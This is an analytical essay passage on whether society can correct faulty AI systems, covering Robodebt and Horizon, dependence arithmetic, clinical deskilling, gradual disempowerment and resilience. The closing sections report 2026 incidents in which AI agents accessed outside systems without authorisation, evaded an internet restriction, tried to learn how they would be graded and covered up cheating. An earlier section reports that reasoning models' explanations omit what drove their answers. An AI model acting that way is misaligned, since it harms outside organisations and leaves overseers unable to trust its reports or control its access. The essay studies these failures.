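People who expect second chances can reply that society got them. Courts, journalists and official inquiries eventually exposed all four systems, and the governments responsible paid for much of the damage. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings within two years. The famous cases also exaggerate how long denial usually lasts, because an organisation that withdraws a faulty program in its first week doesn't get a royal commission. (On the other hand, nobody can count the systems whose owners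 are still successfully denying that anything is wrong.)

The corrections came too late for some victims. Postmasters died with criminal records, and money cannot undo a year in prison or restore a lost marriage. Robodebt continued for almost three years after newspaper coverage had made its failure clear. Such delays matter more when the harm grows over time. If the damage doubles every six months, three years of denial multiplies it by 64.

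A disaster big enough to threaten civilisation would probably be harder to deny, because it would hurt powerful people too and leave evidence that no single organisation controls. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power plant picked up the radiation. Decades of denial are therefore unlikely after an obvious catastrophe. Denial is more likely beforehand, when the warnings may be minor failures that affect people whom officials find easy to ignore.

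### Whether fluent explanations would shorten the delays

Horizon and Robodebt provided very little explanation of their results. Robodebt's notices did not show how the software had calculated the debt, so people could not easily see that it had spread their earnings over months when they had no job. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and make the underlying rules available to independent experts.

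Modern AI systems can explain their answers, but the explanations may not be true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time. A benefits system with the same weakness could give a claimant a detailed account of her debt that left out the real reason for it.

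People are not very good at spotting such explanations. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced misplaced trust when they made an answer much easier to check. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI system and could follow a highlighted route to see whether it went through a wall.

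Robodebt is a real example of a plausible explanation causing delay, although people rather than an AI system wrote the explanation. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked why the department had changed its mind about the law. Officials replied that they had since altered the scheme to let people correct the tax data. In fact, that had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman did not challenge the scheme's legality in his report, and for the next two years ministers cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

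Better explanations would probably have made less difference inside the organisations, because some people there already had accurate ones. Fujitsu's engineers knew about Horizon's faults, and in 2014 government lawyers had explained the problem with Robodebt's averaging. An explanation is most likely to shorten a delay if it reaches the people the system has accused, or a court, and they can check it against records the owner does not control. Even then, the owner may be unable to stop using the system. Every Post Office branch still depends on a version of Horizon.

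## Dependence on AI systems that cannot be switched off

If somebody switched Horizon off tomorrow, Post Office branches would have no other way to record sales and keep their accounts.

Dependence is a state in which switching off a faulty system would do more immediate harm than leaving it on. Even if the system doesn't resist being switched off, the people in charge tolerate the fault for as long as they think stopping would do more harm than carrying on.

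### How long a fault must last before stopping pays

Suppose a city's hospitals use an AI system to schedule appointments, and a fault in it does 10 units of harm a month. In the first year, the clerks who used to do the scheduling still work there, so switching the system off would cost 100 units in disruption. Five years later the clerks have left, nobody has kept the old forms, and switching it off would cost 1,000 units. (All the figures are invented.)

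Stopping pays if

harm per month × months the fault would otherwise last > cost of stopping.

In the first year, stopping is worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise last more than 100 ÷ 10 = 10 months. Five years later, the fault would have to last more than 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 months, or over eight years.

The hospitals depend on the system in both cases, because switching it off would do more harm in the first month than the fault does. But suppose a repair will take two years. In the first year, managers should switch the system off, because this causes 100 units of harm and prevents 240. Five years later, they should leave it on, because switching it off would do more harm than the 240 units caused by the fault.

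People rarely know how long a repair will take. If the engineers promise to fix the fault within six months, the managers will compare 60 units of harm from the fault with 1,000 from switching the system off, and keep it running. If the engineers make the same promise every six months for ten years, the fault will do 1,200 units of harm, although each decision looked sensible at the time.

The managers could also rebuild the alternative by training new clerks. If this takes a year and costs 200 units, and switching off then costs 100 again, the total is 420 units, including 120 units of harm done during that year. This is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than 42 months. So people can usually escape from dependence if they have time. They don't have time if the harm doubles every month, because a fault that does 10 units of harm in January will have done about 41,000 by the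 end of December. They should then switch the system off at once and accept the cost of 1,000 units, but in January they can't tell this fault from one whose harm stays constant.

### Loss of skill

Stopping an AI system becomes more disruptive partly because people get worse at work they no longer do by themselves. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer.

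*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether it was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies the same doctors had done in the three months before the system was introduced.

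The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the doctors really did become worse by six points, about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI would go home with undetected adenomas. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him (Rogelberg, 2025). He suspects that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

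The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

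The result is harder to interpret because even when the doctors did use the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors first worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across:

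| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, but the part they kept almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

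Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is a better guide to how doctors would perform on the first day of an unexpected outage, and the Norwegian trial to how they would perform a few months after a hospital gives up the system.

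The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. Neither study tested doctors who had learned the job with AI from the start. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. A doctor may recover a neglected skill in a few weeks, but only if she learned it in the first place.

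### Loss of alternatives

People may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to do the scheduling in five years, few will train as schedulers, and employers won't pay for the training. The shortage of schedulers then makes the switch to AI more necessary.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people find out, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

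The dilemma makes undetected errors more costly. Suppose a fault in the scheduling system costs 10 units a month, and the cost of switching the system off rises steadily from 100 to 1,000 units over five years, or by 15 units a month. If the hospitals discover the fault immediately, switching off is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last more than 10 months. If they discover it after two years, switching off costs 460 units and is worthwhile only if the fault would last more than another 46 months.

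Managers may have good reasons to get rid of an alternative. Suppose it costs 2 units a month to keep the clerks in practice, and a two-year fault occurs about once in ten years. Over ten years, the clerks cost 240 units and save the hospitals 140, so letting them go is cheaper. If the fault did 100 units of harm a month instead of 10, the clerks would save 900 units and be worth keeping. But to know this, the managers would have to predict the severity of a fault that nobody has seen.

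Collingridge recommended that people in this position prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover early and reverse cheaply. A city could do this by introducing the system in one hospital at a time, or by keeping one hospital on the old method. Either way, the city would give up some of the savings that made the system attractive.

### Competition between users

An organisation may want to stop using a faulty system but be afraid of what its rivals will do. Suppose two insurers use the same system, and its fault will cost each of them 240 units before the supplier fixes it. Either insurer can switch to manual work for 100 units. But if only one switches, it becomes slower than its rival and loses customers worth 300 units to it. The first insurer's results are:

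| | Rival stops | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **First insurer stops** | Loses 100 | Loses 400 |
| **First insurer carries on** | Gains 60 | Loses 240 |

The first insurer is better off carrying on whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both carry on and lose 240 units each. They would have lost only 100 each if both had stopped. A regulator can solve this problem by ordering both to stop. The insurers have even less reason to stop if their customers bear most of the harm.

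Competition can also push companies to correct faults. If the fault cost each insurer 500 units instead of 240, each would do better by stopping even if the other carried on. Customers also leave a company whose mistakes they can see. Competition is therefore most likely to preserve faults that cost the company little or that customers don't notice.

No regulator can order all countries to stop adopting military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a government may look irresponsible if it refuses to adopt better military AI. But as AI takes over more of the work, military operations may become too complex for people to oversee. Although countries usually worry mainly about falling behind, the paper suggests that each might instead insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

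### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over events even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these institutions on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
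3. If AI does this work instead, people will lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems will be better than people at earning the rewards.
5. Problems in one institution will spread to others. For example, a company can spend its profits from AI on lobbying for weaker rules.
6. If all these institutions drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to influence events or even to meet their basic needs.

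The first two steps describe the present and are fairly easy to accept. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of US economic output goes to labour and that consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. A company that ignored both workers and consumers would not last long.

To support the third step, they compare a future state that relies on taxes from AI companies to countries that rely on oil revenue. A government with oil money needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. This tendency is real but not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

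The fifth step is the most original because it explains why obvious remedies might fail. If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from the market but make them more vulnerable to the government, because they would depend on it for their living just as it stopped depending on them for taxes.

None of this requires persistent goals. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not the work of a single agent. Such a loss of control is hard to correct in the usual way, because investigators looking for the faulty system might find that every system was working.

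Critics doubt that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or influence may organise, protest and change the law. He still thinks AI could cause serious social conflict, and he lists lock-in among the forces that may shape the outcome. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

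Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply. They think elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. But this describes a late stage of the process. Before then, people would have had many years in which their votes still mattered, and Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why voters would not have used those votes to stop the process.

Other critics think the argument shows how a few people could gain too much power, rather than how everyone could lose it. If AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders can tell them to protect shareholders' interests. Defenders answer that an AI system may serve an institution rather than the person nominally in charge. The British tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how it is spent. The critics reply that British kings' loss of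 power was obvious at the time, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown by an invasion.

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could hand decisions to AI systems it doesn't directly control and still keep control of the things it cares about. An airline passenger doesn't fly the plane, but she chooses where to go and can usually expect to get there.

The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore better at explaining how correction could become very difficult than at showing that it will become impossible. The argument assumes that AI will replace most human work and that people will not react effectively while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change as it happens, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. But they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

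### Two meanings of "one try"

People who say that humanity has only one try with advanced AI may mean one of two things. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, distinguished them in a forum comment on 24 June 2024. He was responding to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors that said people must align a powerful AI system on the first attempt.

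The first meaning is that everyone will die if the first general AI system is misaligned. Barnett rejects this because early general systems are too weak to overpower humanity, and people can learn from many of them before a stronger one arrives. He adds that if "first try" just means the last system people build before they lose power, "last try" would be more accurate.

The second meaning is that people may be unable to reverse the decision to use AI widely, just as they can't go back to living without electricity or the internet. Barnett thinks this may be true, but he says the same of almost every useful technology, so he doesn't think it tells us much about how to handle AI in particular.

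A system without persistent goals has no reason to overpower anyone, so the first meaning of "cannot be switched off" mostly does not apply to it. The second still does, because people can come to depend on a system whatever its goals are.

Barnett is right that a decision can be irreversible without being dangerous, but irreversibility isn't harmless just because it is common. It matters whether people can still repair the technology once they can no longer give it up.

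### When people can repair AI like an electricity grid

Societies depend on electricity at least as much as they are likely to depend on AI in the near future, yet they repair the grid all the time. When a transformer fails, engineers disconnect it, send the power by another route and install a new one, so nobody has to choose between keeping the faulty transformer and living without electricity. In the hospital example, if replacing the faulty part of the scheduling system cost 20 units, the repair would be worthwhile for any fault that would otherwise last more than two months, even if abandoning the whole system cost 1,000.

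This reply works for AI when the fault is in one model and another model can take over. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, for example, ChatGPT's users got the previous version back without giving up ChatGPT. A company can prepare for such a replacement by keeping old versions and testing a second supplier's model on its own work.

Replacing a faulty AI system takes more than another supplier. Signal was unavailable for hours during the AWS outage of October 2025, even though other companies also rent out computing. The replacement also has to be free of the original fault, and different AI models often make the same mistakes. If every available model underestimates the same risk, a hospital that changes suppliers will pay for the move without correcting the error. The hospital also needs staff who can tell whether the new model is better, and this is harder for them if they have lost the skills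 that the old system replaced.

Even a successful replacement can take too long. Leaded petrol could be phased out without drivers giving up their cars, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about it.

The comparison with electricity fails when the problem isn't in any component. If a government has stopped listening to its citizens because it no longer needs their taxes, installing a better model will not make it start again. Nor will a better model solve the problem of a hospital that has no staff left who can work without AI. In both cases, people would have to change the arrangement itself, which could be nearly as disruptive as switching everything off.

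Electricity grids also depend on themselves, because most large power stations need electricity from the grid to start. These stations can't restart on their own after a total blackout, so grid operators pay a few stations to keep equipment that can start them without outside power. AI developers would need a similar backup if their engineers could no longer find and fix faults in AI models without help from AI models.

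## Resilience and the record of correction so far

Grid operators pay for equipment that can restart a power station, although they don't know what will cause the next blackout. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called this kind of preparation resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and preventing them. He thought governments relied too much on anticipation.

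### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Wildavsky mainly argued against the rule that nobody should try anything new until someone has shown it is safe. People learn what is safe mostly by trying things, so the rule would stop them from learning it. The rule could also lead to deaths. A new drug may harm some patients but save many more, and a regulator who keeps it off the market to prevent the harm also prevents it from saving anyone.

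Anticipation can also waste money on dangers that never arrive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a town faces 100 possible dangers, and one will strike in the next ten years, but nobody knows which. That one will do £150 million of damage if the town is unprepared. Guarding against each danger costs £1 million, so guarding against all of them costs £100 million. A good emergency service costs £20 million and would limit the damage from any of them to £50 million, for a total of £70 million.

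The emergency service is therefore the better choice. But if experts can narrow the list to ten dangers, it costs only £10 million to guard against them. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger reliably and know what to do about it, but he thought they usually couldn't.

He trusted trial and error most when errors are small and spread out. If farmers try a new seed in a few fields at a time, a bad seed will ruin a few harvests and the other farmers will hear about it. If they all plant it in the same spring, they will find out that it is bad only when the harvest fails everywhere and causes a famine.

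The philosopher Robert Goodin had objected that people can learn by trial and error only if their errors are small and they notice them quickly. He thought nuclear power failed both tests. The same objection applies to any AI system whose first serious error could be enormous, so Wildavsky's argument supports second chances only where something keeps the errors small.

### How aviation learned from its accidents

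Commercial aviation shows how much trial and error can achieve. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights. More people died in 2025, largely because of an Air India crash that killed 260 people.

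Several conditions made this learning possible. A crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, and it leaves wreckage and flight recorders for investigators to study. In many countries the investigators are independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, and can demand evidence from all three. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence, so the industry learns from near misses. Airlines fly a few designs millions of times, which reveals rare faults, and regulators can ground a faulty design while other aircraft keep flying.

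Even so, the industry sometimes fixes a fault only after more than one crash. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software, relying on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The regulator reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346, and regulators around the world then grounded the design for at least 20 months.

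The software had no goals, and the regulator already knew about the fault when the second plane crashed. Society could recover from this mistake because each failure destroyed only one aircraft.

### Why error-prone AI might be bad business

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to give AI systems important jobs only after they have done well in less important ones. If somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

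They also expect customers and courts to punish companies for accidents. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in the field, Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and later shut down. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He points out that companies are taking almost the opposite approach with AI agents, releasing them with great abilities but poor reliability.

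The car example is better evidence for regulation than for the market. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the regulators' role as small but helpful, but they say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. They accept that the market failed in other industries, such as meatpacking and steamboats, until regulators made companies pay for the harm they did. They also accept that social media companies have escaped much of this pressure, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

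They expect little pressure between countries to cut corners on safety, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and accidents at power stations turned the public in many countries against nuclear power.

Their argument has two explicit exceptions. They leave out military AI because much of it is secret and countries compete over it differently. They also concede that a company could be so large that its failure would cause civilisation to collapse, in which case its later bankruptcy would not matter. For example, an AI agent that controlled nearly every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale.

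To guard against the second exception, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend decentralisation, so that no single developer's failure reaches everyone. They also want governments to build resilience through early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on the same few models. But they acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to publish their models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

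In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask why governments have done so little of this. A president can restrict an AI company with one order, while resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to do a lot of routine work well. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the history of other technologies is a poor guide to AI because its dangers can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that resilience helps wherever a danger comes from. That is true only of dangers people can recover from, the same limit that Goodin's objection places on Wildavsky's argument.

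### Whether the least cautious users set the pace

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong users. It says the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a program that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient immediately. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

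This figure shows that people can adopt AI without the institutional tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Hospitals haven't necessarily handed over control, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. The group's other example is Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. After an update, it called itself "MechaHitler" and abused users for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went back to using it.

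A simple calculation shows why the least cautious users matter. Suppose 20 companies develop powerful AI, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of skipping a vital precaution in a given year. The chance that at least one skips it that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, even though the average company is careful. Society can learn from the resulting accident if it harms only that company and its customers, but the other companies' caution doesn't help much if the harm can spread.

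Unlike this objection, the AI Futures Project's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's safety measures depends on the AI system having goals of its own. The group accepts that monitoring and limited access can control AI at roughly human level, but it compares using them against a hostile superintelligence to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A system without persistent goals is not plotting against its owners, so the comparison has little bearing on it.

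### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which neither company had intended. These incidents test the two positions better than forecasts do, because people had to detect the failures, trace them and respond.

The first incident to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and, according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), reported it to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and began to contain them. It disclosed this publicly later that month.

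The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Fowler (2026) recounts in *Fragments* that the company found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, and that they had happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

OpenAI also reviewed its earlier tests. By 12 August it had noticed that one of its agents had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, and staff saw the message the next day, according to documents released in November and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister made the incident public later in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI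 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI had used a publicly listed email address, and it says its agent saw no personal health records.

| | Began | First noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Attack ended 13 July; OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role in late July |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | Late July, by Anthropic | Anthropic had halted outside cyber evaluations by 31 August | 30 July |
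| Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Apparently over before anyone noticed | Late September |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare access and another 29 days to tell the agency. The harm was small and apparently did not grow, so the delay mattered less than it might have.

### What the companies changed

According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in training models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay over Medicare. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and will monitor the training of new models more closely.

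Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for the review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

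These changes did not immediately prevent a repeat. According to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, describes OpenAI's new outside evaluators as "somewhat embedded" in the company. It also notes another rise in cyber incidents that week, though the affected organisations mostly blamed overloaded systems or rushed repairs rather than attacks. Australia has set up a taskforce on the Medicare access and, according to Information Age, plans new legislation in 2027.

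### How the two positions fare

Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September. They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

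These are large concessions. In the 2025 essay, people rely on an AI system only after it has proved reliable in safe settings, but here the tests themselves did the damage. They also harmed other organisations and, in the Medicare case, another country. This weakens the claim that accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, at least for software connected to the internet.

But the incidents also support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The two point out that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, and that the reaction was fierce. OpenAI gave up a planned release, which suggests that unreliable agents can be bad for business. One detected attack also led two companies to search their records and find others, much as airlines inspect similar aircraft after a crash.

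The AI Futures Project's point about careless users is harder to judge from these cases. They involved OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is known as the least cautious developer. Basic precautions failed even at these companies, so a plan that relies on every developer taking them looks weak. The UK's AI Security Institute had the same trouble. Security writer Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"* quotes its finding that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test (about 8 percent).

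Investigators also lacked some of the advantages of air accident investigators, who can demand the flight recorder. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, independently investigated the Hugging Face attack. They estimated that about 700 agents took part, but they reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. The AI agents that helped with the analysis also repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident in their conclusions.

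Silicon Prairies argues that society should even welcome such incidents, and compares them to the Morris worm of 1988. A student's experiment went wrong and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and institutions used the warning to prepare for deliberate attacks. Within weeks, the US government funded a centre to coordinate responses. But in 2003 a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

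### What the agents' short-term goals show

In all three cases the agents seem to have had goals limited to a single episode. Those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation would grade them, and the one that accessed Medicare's data was looking for answers to a task. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but notes that they broke instructions and covered up cheating.

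A goal that ends with the task can therefore still lead agents to harm outsiders and to make their behaviour harder to detect. But the agents were bad at hiding their traces, and there is no sign that they tried to stop the later investigations. That fits the narrower premise that a system without persistent goals has no reason to protect its mistakes after its task ends. People might not catch a system with persistent goals as easily.

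The Hugging Face case is also less clear-cut than the other two. MINT Research reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If messages outlast the agents that wrote them, later agents can take up an earlier agent's aim. That aim then starts to resemble a persistent goal, even if no single agent keeps it.

A system with no goals at all would have had no reason to cover up cheating. But the long delay in disclosing the Medicare access was due more to OpenAI, which didn't look at its records for weeks and then waited to learn more before telling anyone. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the access might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.
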